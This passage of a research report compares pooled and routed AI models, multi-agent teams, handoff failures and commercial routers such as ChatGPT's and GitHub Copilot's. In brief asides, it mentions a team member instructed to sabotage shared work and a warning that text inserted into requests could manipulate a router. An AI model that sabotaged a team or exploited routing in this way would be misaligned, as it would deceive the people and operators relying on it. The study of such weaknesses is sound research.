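Other companies have reported similar gains, again with closed models in the important roles. A rival vendor's post, *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, reports a score of 70.6 on DRACO for a panel of open and closed models with Opus 4.8 as the writer. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that a combination of Fable 5, Opus 5 and the open Kimi K3 solved 14 of 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with nine for a single model. Fable 5 wrote the combined answer on nearly every turn and accounted for 77% of the cost, while Kimi K3 accounted for 4%. Nous Research, which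 develops open models, claims that its version of Mixture-of-Agents beats Opus 4.8 by 8% and GPT-5.5 by 11% (Noqta, 2026), but the example panel contains both of those models, and the claim rests on the company's own unreleased benchmark.

### Pools with only open models

An open-only version of Fusion would be easy to set up. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion* page, customers can replace the judge and every model on the panel. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a version that people can run themselves, choosing the panel and judge. It cites OpenRouter's DRACO results but doesn't offer its own results in their place.

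Research on debate, a related method in which models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, has also relied on closed models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys 151 approaches, of which 66 used only closed models, 53 used both closed and open-weight models, and 32 used only open-weight models.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compares an open-only team with a closed one. Each team had 16 copies of a single model, which divided up the work themselves. On one level of tasks, the team of DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 and the team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875. On the next level, DeepSeek led by 0.629 to 0.594, but that difference could be due to chance. The DeepSeek team cost about 24 times less. However, Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and, as on AlpacaEval, the judge was a model, in this case GPT-5.4.

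The June results on DRACO allow a rough guess about how a stronger open pool would score. If DeepSeek V4 Pro gained as much from combining its own answers as Opus 4.8 did, it would score about 67, ahead of Fable 5 alone. Thomas didn't test this, and the same estimate based on DeepSeek's May score is 47. An open-only pool could plausibly match the closed models of mid-2026 on research reports that a model grades, but the evidence is thin.

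There is less reason to expect pooled open models to match closed ones on hard problems with right answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, combining repeated answers from one model added about three points on MMLU and CRUX and almost nothing on MATH. Pools of many models faced some questions that every model in the pool got wrong. None of the comparisons in this section includes GPT-6 Astra. Tom Tunguz's (2026) chart of Chatbot Arena scores shows closed models pulling ahead again in 2026, after open models had kept pace for almost a year.

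The open models in these panels, like those in the Conductor's pool, are general ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

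## How well do specialists handle tasks that need several fields at once?

Most of the tests described so far use questions that each cover one subject, so a pool can do well on them even if its models never combine their work. Many real requests need knowledge of several subjects in one answer. How much this lowers the performance of a pool of specialists depends on how the subjects are connected.

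### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

The X-ray request is easy to divide between a translation model and a coding model because the translation does not depend on the chart. The translation model can finish first, and the coding model then needs only a short list of widths, units and dates.

Designing a clinical trial is different. Suppose researchers want to test a new drug for high blood pressure. They need biology to decide what to measure and how large an effect to expect, statistics to decide how many patients to enrol, and law to decide whom they may enrol and what the comparison group may receive. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

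n ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where δ is the difference between the groups that the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much blood pressure varies between patients. If the drug should lower blood pressure by 5 units more than a placebo and σ is 10, each group needs 64 patients. But the rules may not allow doctors to leave these patients untreated, in which case the comparison group has to take an existing drug. The expected difference then falls to perhaps 2.5 units, and each group needs 256 patients. If the hospital can't find that many, the researchers have to look for a measurement that varies less, and then check whether regulators accept it as evidence that the drug works.

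A legal specialist could correctly answer a question about placebos with no sign that its answer had quadrupled the size of the trial. A statistics specialist would have no reason to doubt the 5 units it received. The trial goes wrong unless something in the system connects the two.

### A worked example of handoffs

Suppose a task has six steps, and specialists get each step right 95% of the time. There are also six handoffs, one to give the request to the first specialist and five to pass results between specialists, and each keeps the needed information 95% of the time. The task succeeds only if all twelve go well, so the specialists' success rate is 0.95⁶ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 54%. A general model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no handoffs, succeeds 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. If each handoff keeps the information only 90% of the time, the specialists' success rate falls to 39%.

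These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice a later step may expose an earlier mistake, or one mistake may cause several others.

With one handoff per step, the specialists outperform the general model if s × h is greater than g, where s is a specialist's accuracy on a step, h is the reliability of a handoff and g is the general model's accuracy on a step. In the example, h must be above about 94.7%. A longer task widens the gap between the two systems but doesn't change which one is more accurate.

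The number of handoffs matters more. If the first three steps belong to one field and the last three to another, two handoffs are enough. If two other specialists have to comment on every step before the work moves on, as in the trial, each step needs three handoffs.

| Handoffs in the six-step task | Pool's success, 95% handoffs | Pool's success, 90% handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 60% |
| 6 | 54% | 39% |
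| 18 | 29% | 11% |

The general model stays at 53% in every case. So with the same models and the same quality of communication, specialists can be clearly better than the general model at a task that splits into separate parts and much worse at one that doesn't.

### Parallel and sequential work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured something close to what is lost in the handoffs. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations. In the first kind of team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. The third had a controller, and the fourth had a controller and let the agents talk to each other. Every system had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team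 could do less reasoning than the single agent.

| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Team with a controller (%) | Best of the four kinds of team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
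| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent read the news, another searched company filings, a third looked at operations, and the controller combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and could not cover them in enough depth. In PlanCraft, where each move changes which materials are left for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

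Some of the loss in PlanCraft came from splitting up jobs that were too small. To craft one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. A good controller would give such a task to one agent. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but the results varied too much for that average to be of much use. The software and command-line results are also rough, since each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

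The 2026 paper *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* similarly describes the earlier research as showing gains on work that can run in parallel and losses on tightly connected work. It adds that teams can help when a task has more material than one agent can hold at a time.

Kim and colleagues' teams had no real specialists, only general models with different instructions, usually copies of the same model. In the terms of the worked example, s was no higher than g, so the teams had the drawbacks of handing work over without the better accuracy expected from specialists. On software repair, the loss was small, and moderately better specialists could make up for it. On PlanCraft, a team with a controller succeeded half as often as one agent, so specialists would need a very large advantage to make up the difference.

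*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison by Xu and others in which simple single agents often matched or beat teams, at much lower cost, when given the same tools and retrieved documents.

Weaker models may not benefit from working in teams. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of one to seven agents on command-line tasks, using two models of different ability. Extra agents raised accuracy only when the underlying model was good enough, and a medium-sized team got the best results. Cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, whereas Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, which may explain why their teams gained so little on similar tasks. Even the best systems were unreliable, and fewer than half of the tasks they solved were solved consistently across runs.

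### Teams that don't follow their expert

A pool of specialists usually has one expert on any given question. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams make good use of that expert. They had four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some much stronger than others, hold a four-round discussion, then took the majority answer. On five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. If the best member scored 80%, the team would score between about 47% and 75%.

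Telling a team of models which member had the most expertise on a problem helped only a little, even after an automatic search for the most persuasive wording. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did this more. Human teams usually perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. Because the models compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the work did little damage.

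A majority vote also lets three non-experts overrule one expert. A controller that returned the expert's answer would avoid that, so these results apply more to free discussion than to the systems in earlier sections.

The same team used a group exercise that is closer to the clinical trial. Four models have to rank candidates for student president. The information they all have favours the wrong candidate, and each model also has private information about one candidate. The group can find the best candidate only by combining all the private information. Pappu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark of 65 tasks of this type, on which leading models, much like people, failed to combine scattered information. Neither test requires much specialised knowledge, and the hard part is getting each member to mention what the others don't know.

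### How handoffs fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of teams of language models at work. The teams, built with seven popular software packages, failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the package. Teamwork may not have caused every failure, since one model might fail some of the same tasks alone.

Experts read 150 of the records closely and sorted the problems into 14 types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* groups these under poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. In one case, an agent that handled a phone knew what kind of username an app required but didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask, and the login kept failing. Either agent could have prevented this with one sentence. In the X-ray example, that sentence would be a note about the decimal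 comma.

A more basic problem is that small open models may not write a handoff the software can read. *MASLab* (2025) examines AgentVerse, a system in which a language model must first list the agents it wants in a fixed format. With Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on MMLU-Pro and 57% of those on the MATH benchmark. The researchers chose this case because its results stood out, so it shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. A model trained heavily on one field may be even less dependable at writing handoffs, since BAR's specialists needed general chat examples in their training to keep their other abilities.

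### Joining two models inside the network

The systems above pass text between models. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, instead connected a specialist to a general model through their internal representations. Google researchers developed the method, which they call Composition to Augment Language Models, or CALM. Neither model's own weights change. At several depths in the network, a small trained link computes

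H′ = H_B + f_cross(f_proj(H_A), H_B),

where H_A is the specialist's representation of the text and H_B is the general model's. The function f_proj converts H_A to the size that the general model uses, and f_cross picks out what is relevant to the current token. The general model adds this to its own representation and carries on. Since the link operates at every token, the specialist can influence the answer throughout, as the trial design would require.

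The best-known test used an invented code. Bansal and colleagues assigned a number to each of 25,000 short strings and trained a small model to memorise them. They then linked it to a larger general model that could do arithmetic but had never seen the code. If three strings stand for 10, 22 and 24, the joined model has to work out that the first plus the second minus the third is 8. The examples used to train the link covered only 20% of the strings.

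| Task | Small model alone (%) | General model alone (%) | Joined by CALM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace strings with their numbers | 98.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| Arithmetic with ordinary numbers | 4.2 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Arithmetic with strings | 0.7 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

A router would fail at the last task, because neither model can do it alone. But the task splits into two steps, so a controller could have the small model replace the strings and the general model do the sum. Based on the scores in the first two rows, this should succeed about 0.981 × 0.737 ≈ 72% of the time. Bansal and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The joined model did better than 72%, but it also did better with strings than with ordinary numbers, so the two sets of problems may not be equally hard.

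The gains were smaller on tasks that people might give an assistant. One test used school mathematics problems in languages with little training text, which require both knowledge of the language and mathematical reasoning. On average across ten such languages, the language specialist solved 5.0%, the general model 22.5% and the joined model 25.0%. Further training on the languages raised the general model's score only to 22.6%. The joined model beat both of its parts in 18 of the 25 languages tested. In programming, the joined model solved 22.5% of HumanEval, against 19.5% for the coding specialist and 16.4% for the general model. Training the general model on code instead raised its score to 24.3% but badly damaged its ability to explain code in words, which the joined model kept.

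CALM needs the weights of both models, which open release provides, and some examples that call for both skills. Bansal and colleagues say it can join any models. If so, specialists from unrelated base models could cooperate without exchanging text. But the tests used only models from Google's PaLM2 family, and the larger partner was always a general model that supplied the reasoning.

### What the tests leave out

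Mathematics in a less common language is a simple mixed-field test that combines two skills. Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, but most of its questions involve only one. Fugu-Ultra led there by 0.2 points, so its controller added little even though it could call on closed general models. None of the experiments in this section tested a pool of only narrow models on a mixed-field task. Kim and colleagues list teams of models with specialised training as a subject for future work.

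In a test of 13 teams of mixed models on web research, those with a controller scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their strongest member. However, the models tested differed in overall strength, whereas specialists would differ in what each is good at.

In *NGENT*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that the next generation of agents must combine many fields in one system, partly because an agent that is good at coding or controlling a computer is often poor at other work. They base this argument on trends in how developers build models and on what users want. Their experiments test whether one model can be both capable and convincingly human in conversation, not whether a single agent does better than a pool of specialists.

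### Better controllers and shared memory

Defenders of combined systems can reply that handoffs will become more reliable as software improves. In the worked example, a controller that detected and repaired half of the failed handoffs would raise handoff reliability from 90% to 95% and the pool's success rate from 39% to 54%.

Kim and colleagues counted how often agents left out information that a step needed. The rate was 24.1% in teams whose members worked alone and 8.3% in teams whose controller checked their work. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, but numerical errors, such as faulty unit conversions, fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. A controller thus seems better at noticing missing information than wrong figures. Teams with a controller also took about 28 turns per task, while a single agent took about seven.

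The reported error growth, 17.2-fold in teams without checks and 4.4-fold in teams under a controller, is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

Training the controller also helps. Orchestrator-8B, the small controller from ToolOrchestra, beat much larger controllers that had only written instructions. Cemri and colleagues achieved gains of 9.4% and 15.6% by changing the design of one system, but concluded that the remaining failures need more than simple fixes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts failures by type so that monitoring software can catch them early. Its categories come from a limited set of systems, and the paper does not show that they hold in ordinary use.

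The controller may also matter less than the models it directs. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with strong workers and a weak controller did better than teams with weak workers and a strong controller, for all three companies' models. This is encouraging for systems in which a small controller directs excellent specialists, as long as the specialists' strength in their own fields helps as much as the workers' general strength did in those tests.

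There is less evidence for shared memory. A single agent sees everything that has happened so far, but a team has to compress it into messages, so letting every model read one common record should prevent some loss of information. Kim and colleagues didn't vary this part of the design. Sakana AI found that sharing the full record has a drawback, because the second model tends to follow the first one's theory of the problem. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* favours passing short summaries, which saves tokens but risks leaving out an important detail.

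A common record also helps only models that can understand it. A coding specialist that can't read Portuguese couldn't use the original X-ray report, and in the clinical trial a statistics specialist would need to know enough law to see that a rule about placebos changes its calculation. The more closely a task's fields depend on one another, the more each specialist has to learn about the others' fields.

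## How do commercial AI products route requests among models?

Most commercial products use a router to choose a single model for the whole request. This avoids losing information, which can happen each time one specialized model passes work to another. The routers choose from pools that consist mostly of general models.

### ChatGPT's automatic switching

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a set of models under one name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, how complex it was, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage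 limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

The fast model succeeded GPT-4o and the reasoning model succeeded o3, so the pool contained only general models. The router mainly decided how much computation to use for each question. Analytics Insight reports that ChatGPT also sent sensitive prompts to the reasoning model, though the system card doesn't list sensitivity among the router's criteria.

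When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed the menu for choosing a model. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that users complained that GPT-5's answers were "sterile" and short, and that some grieved for GPT-4o, which they had considered a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that problems in the rollout had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. He admitted that the company had underestimated people's attachment to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for Plus subscribers.

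Other users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. The Decoder reported that paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests had also shrunk sharply. OpenAI responded by letting users choose among Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and by raising the limit to 3,000 Thinking messages a week, an increase it called temporary. Outsiders could not check whether the router was steering requests as users suspected. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's models are a black box, so even GPT-4 might have used a router without anyone knowing.

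For free users, the router seems to have raised OpenAI's costs. In the four months after the launch, their use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a second-hand summary. The router also hurt daily user numbers, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users now got the fast model unless they chose Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was "to maximise choice", according to the release note reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Gizmodo attributed the change to costs in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

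Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router, but it became less prominent. OpenAI retired both original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026. A month later, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to an OpenAI note that Devicebase reposted as *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Under GPT-5.5, the next main version, OpenAI also let large organisations set the router to use a smaller reasoning model.

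In August 2026, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began giving paying users both quick and considered answers, with a slider for thinking time (ETV Bharat, *ChatGPT Removes Text Chat Limit For Free Users*, 2026). OpenAI had announced this plan a year earlier in the GPT-5 system card. Since the release of GPT-6, OpenAI has offered paying users a list of thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, plus larger Pro models. Free users have a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button. Users now largely control through a setting what the router used to decide by choosing between two models.

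### The router in GitHub Copilot

Microsoft has published a much more detailed account of a router in everyday use. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in the VS Code editor.

Instead of predicting which model will answer correctly, HyDRA estimates how much of four skills a request needs: reasoning, writing code, debugging and using tools. A small encoder with 149 million parameters reads the user's latest message, up to 512 tokens, along with a few flags, such as whether the message contains an error report. A separate file lists each model's price and its strength in each skill, which Microsoft works out from public benchmarks. For each model m, the software computes a shortfall

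s(m) = Σₖ wₖ · max(0, rₖ − cₘₖ),

where rₖ is the need for skill k, cₘₖ is the model's strength in it and wₖ is a weight. It then calls the cheapest model whose shortfall is no greater than a threshold τ.

Suppose a user asks for help with an intermittent fault, and the encoder estimates the needs as 0.6 for reasoning, 0.3 for writing code, 0.7 for debugging and 0.2 for tools. A small model has strengths of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, in the same order. With every weight set to 1, it falls short by 0.2 in reasoning and 0.3 in debugging, a total of 0.5. Its spare strength in writing code and using tools doesn't count. A large model with strengths of 0.7, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.5 falls short only in debugging, by 0.05. The router calls the large model when τ is 0.2 and the small one when τ is 0.6.

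Microsoft can add a model just by editing the file. Over four months, it added six models and removed three without retraining the encoder.

To produce the training data, a cheap model and a strong one answered the same request, and a third model scored both answers on the four skills. The larger the strong model's lead in a skill, the more the request was assumed to need that skill. These scores agreed only modestly with human judgement (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The finished encoder did better, at 0.40, but its estimates for tool use matched human ratings no better than chance, even though tool use is one of the two most heavily weighted skills.

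Users can bypass the router by picking a model themselves. Microsoft has built a view that shows the chosen model and the four scores, but it was still an internal prototype when Garg and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge that, for users who haven't chosen a model, the router accepts a small expected loss of quality to reduce cost.

The router also rarely switches models during a conversation, because companies that run models charge about 90% less for text that a model has already processed, and switching forfeits the discount. HyDRA chooses a model at the first message and chooses again only after the software has condensed the conversation's history. If an easy conversation becomes hard before then, the user keeps the model that suited the opening question.

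### What Copilot's router saves

Microsoft compared the new router with its previous one for 14 days, with nearly a million users in each group. The typical answer finished 6.4% sooner, errors per turn fell 17.7%, and the cost of each request to a model fell 2.3%. Total cost stayed about the same because people made more requests. Garg and colleagues also estimate a saving of 7% to 20% compared with using the most expensive model for everyone, but the trial didn't test that comparison.

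An offline test on 8,040 Copilot requests raises doubt about how much the skill estimates contribute. The router chose among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex. Garg and colleagues used a language model as judge to measure quality as a percentage of what an oracle would achieve, and they measured savings relative to always calling Sonnet. GPT-5.3-Codex alone reached 83.4% quality and saved 9.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini alone reached 77.4% and saved 70.3%. At its more cautious setting, the router reached 80.6% and saved 37.5%.

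Random routing would have done as well. Sending a random 46% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini and the rest to GPT-5.3-Codex would save the same 37.5% and, on these figures, reach 80.7% quality. At its cheaper setting, the router reached 79.1%, compared with 78.8% for a random mix. Speed and reliability may still justify the router, but in this test it had almost no success identifying which requests needed the better model.

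### Azure and OpenRouter

Cloud companies and marketplaces sell routing to other businesses. Garg and colleagues tested the router in Microsoft's Azure Foundry and OpenRouter's automatic mode on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Customers can trade cost against quality by choosing a mode in Azure's router, such as Quality or Balanced, or a number on OpenRouter's scale, where 0 means the best quality. All the routers in the test chose among the same three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

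The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the quality that a random mix of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini would reach at the same saving.

| System | Saving against GPT-5.2 (%) | Quality (% of oracle) | Random mix (% of oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 for everything | 0.0 | 93.4 | Not applicable |
| OpenRouter, best quality | 4.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Copilot's router, cautious | 16.2 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
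| Azure, Quality | 36.3 | 82.9 | 85.3 |
| Copilot's router, thrifty | 44.1 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| OpenRouter, lower cost | 44.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Azure, Balanced | 66.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5-mini for everything | 90.1 | 73.2 | Not applicable |

Azure's router and OpenRouter's did slightly worse than the random mix, and Copilot's did slightly better. The largest difference was about ten repairs out of 500, so any of these differences could be due to luck. OpenRouter's automatic mode had also scored below a random choice of model in LLMRouterBench.

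Nearly all software repairs are fairly hard, so a router gains little by sorting them by difficulty. Garg and colleagues expect bigger savings in ordinary use, where more requests are trivial. That is plausible, but the router didn't beat a random mix on their Copilot requests either, and those came from ordinary use. Since Microsoft makes two of the three products, an independent comparison would be useful.

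### HuggingChat Omni

Hugging Face added a router to its HuggingChat assistant later in 2025. The router chose from more than 100 open models, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*.

Omni originally chose a model for each message by topic. A Hugging Face team member, victor, in *[NEW] HuggingChat Omni*, gave four examples: a question about choosing between two job offers went to DeepSeek-R1, a request for a web component to Qwen3-Coder, a short mystery story to Kimi K2, and a sentence to translate into French to Cohere's Command A Translate. Two of the four models are specialists, one for code and one for translation. Each route had a plain-language description, a main model and some substitutes, and a router with 1.5 billion parameters matched every new message to a description. The router's documentation, Katanemo's *Arch-Router-1.5B*,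 presents this as a way to route by the preferences of whoever writes the descriptions instead of by benchmark scores.

Users could see which model was answering, so Omni's routing was more transparent than ChatGPT's or Copilot's. The launch announcement gives no figures on quality or savings.

Users replying to the announcement complained mostly about limits and missing features. Several used up their free credit within a day and found that it did not renew daily, and others missed web search or the previous version's custom assistants. Staff said abuse had nearly broken the old service, promised to restore some features, and recommended the paid plan.

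A few complaints were about the routing itself. Omni sent messages to outside companies that run the models, and one user called it unacceptable for the system to choose a company with its own privacy rules. Staff replied that people could block particular companies in their settings. Other users asked for routing that put free or cheap models first.

Hugging Face has since removed the learned router from the software behind HuggingChat. According to the current *LLM Router* documentation, three fixed rules now choose the model. A message with an image goes to a model that can read images, a conversation with outside tools goes to a model that can use them, and everything else goes to a default model. The default in the example settings is Kimi K2.6, a general model that also handles tools. The public site may use other models, but the software's standard rules no longer include a route for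 code or translation.

### How deployed systems fail

Microsoft examined the 50 requests on which Copilot's router had lost the most quality. In 40% of them the user's intention was ambiguous, in 35% the task was harder than it looked, and in 25% the training label was wrong. For example, "Why does this test fail?" looks easy, but the answer depends on project files that the router doesn't read. Garg and colleagues also warn that someone could add chosen text to a request to make the router more likely to pick an expensive model.

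Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and sorted them into 23 types in five groups. Of the incidents, 97 came from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies.

| Where the failure began | Share of incidents (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3 | A search index no longer matches the model that queries it |
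| Generation | 20.7 | A language model invents facts when its documents are poor |
| Tools | 19.3 | One slow service holds up everything that waits for it |
| Orchestration | 18.7 | A component retries a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 16.0 | Two components encode text or numbers differently |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that looked normal but was wrong. Operators took 4.2 days on average to notice such a failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At one company, a routine job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into vectors, while the component that encoded users' questions kept the old one. The search then returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

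In 22% of the incidents, a result had the correct format but the wrong meaning. The X-ray assistant's misplaced decimal is this kind of error, because a check that the width is a number would accept 12 cm. Paul and Nandy introduced faults into a six-component test system and found that checks on meaning, such as whether a value lies in a plausible range, caught 81% of errors that had passed the format checks. They didn't test a live product, and the figure may be lower for systems with more components.

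The taxonomy's 15 named types of failure cover 84% of the incidents, and none of them is a poor choice of model. The taxonomy could be missing many poor choices, though, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and either visibly affected users or set off an alert. When a router picks a weak model, the user gets a mediocre answer that nobody reports.

### Mostly sizes of general model

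Products whose makers describe their model pools usually route each request to either a cheaper general model or a more expensive one. ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Copilot's test pool had small and large models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the closest to a specialist was GPT-5.3-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. LiteLLM, whose software connects businesses to many models, offers a router that sends a request to a more capable model if the request is too long for the cheap model or contains an image the cheap model can't read.

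This arrangement gives the company running the router a financial incentive to choose cheaper models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that Cursor, a code editor, charges a fixed price for its automatic mode, so it keeps whatever it saves by calling a cheaper model. Customers do pay less for this mode than for most other models.

Narrow models are common in supporting roles. Prasad (2026) explains in *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* that a typical question to Agentforce, a Salesforce service that answers customers and carries out tasks for businesses, triggers two to four model calls. An embedding model helps find relevant documents, a classifier identifies what the customer wants, and a large language model writes the reply. The embedding model and classifier each do one job and couldn't hold a conversation, so the service's breadth comes from the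 large language model.

When all the models were loaded, the extra coordination added 45 to 80 milliseconds to a reply that took 5 to 8 seconds. But after 15 idle minutes, the first customer waited about 180 seconds because the language model couldn't start until the embedding model had loaded and finished running. Salesforce cut this to about 65 seconds by loading all the models as soon as a request reached one of them.

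The first version of Omni is the clearest example here of a public assistant that sent whole requests to specialist models. It switched the conversation to Cohere's translation model when a user wanted a translation, and used its other models for everything else.

### Putting open models behind one interface

Anyone can run *Chat UI*, the Hugging Face software behind HuggingChat. Downloading, installing and starting it takes four commands and two lines of settings, an address and a key. It then finds the available models automatically. These can run on the user's own computer, through the free programs Ollama or llama.cpp, or on the servers of Hugging Face, OpenRouter or another company.

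To set up routing, the user writes a short file that names a model for each of the three rules. For finer choices, the user can download a complete router from NVIDIA, which includes source code and a small open model that sorts requests by intent.

Running the models is harder than connecting them. The example image settings use a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, far too large for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent access to it. That may not cost much, since victor reported paying 65 cents for 1,840 requests to a text model of the same size.

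An assistant set up this way has a router but no controller, so it would send the whole X-ray request to the default model.

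## Which kinds of narrow open model become general when combined?

Whether people could still download large general models such as Kimi K2.6 under a tiered-release policy would depend on where the policy draws the line between narrow and general. A government could allow open release only for models trained on one kind of data, such as protein structures or speech. It could also allow specialist models that developers adapted from a general base model, or allow small general models. What someone could build from the permitted models alone would differ greatly under each of these policies.

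### Models trained on one kind of data

Some open models do a single job. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and Wildbook, which recognises individual animals in photographs to help conservationists track endangered species. Speech-recognition models only turn recordings into text.

Suppose a tier held ten such models, including a translation model trained only on sentence pairs. Ordinary software could connect models wherever one's output suits another's input, for example to turn a Portuguese recording into Portuguese text and then English text. Even if every output suited every input, there would be only 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 chains of up to three steps. Something still has to pick the right chain. If a user asked aloud, "My father's scan came back, what has changed since March?", the speech model could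 transcribe the question and the translation model could translate it, but no model in the tier could infer what the user wanted.

A builder could replace that understanding with a menu from which the user chooses a task, such as "translate" or "predict a protein's shape". The system could then do only the listed tasks, and its breadth would depend on the number of models, growing one task at a time. For the X-ray request, the patient would have to plan the steps.

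This holds only if the rule defines "one kind of data" narrowly. Text is one kind of data, and general chat models first learn from text about every subject, so the rule would have to limit subjects as well as formats. Code is a harder case. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes material that Alibaba's Qwen Team collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. The material includes code reviews and descriptions of faults, mostly in ordinary language. A large model trained only on this material would probably learn a fair amount of English and some general knowledge. The models in the JavaScript experiment described earlier were too small to show how much.

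Anyone can supply the missing controller by downloading a general open model from outside the tier. In 2023, HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to direct single-purpose models. In such a system, the assistant's breadth comes from the general model, while a model like AlphaFold adds an ability that the general model lacks.

A single-purpose model can also be used for harm without a controller. Nobel and colleagues describe pro-China influence operations that used fake accounts with portraits from StyleGAN, which generates faces of people who don't exist. Restricting a tier to single-purpose models limits what people can build from it, but each model still needs its own check for misuse.

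### Specialists adapted from a general model

Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open coding model that the Qwen Team built from the base of its general model, Qwen3-Next. The team trained it on trillions more tokens with an emphasis on code, then on programming tasks where a computer could check its attempts. The table compares it with Qwen3-Next on four broad exams. It also compares two versions of a larger Qwen model, one text-only and one that also reads images, using scores from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

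| Test | Qwen3-Next, general (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (%) | Qwen3 235B, text only (%) | Qwen3-VL 235B, text and images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9 | 80.5 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| GPQA | 73.5 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 58.7 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.3 |

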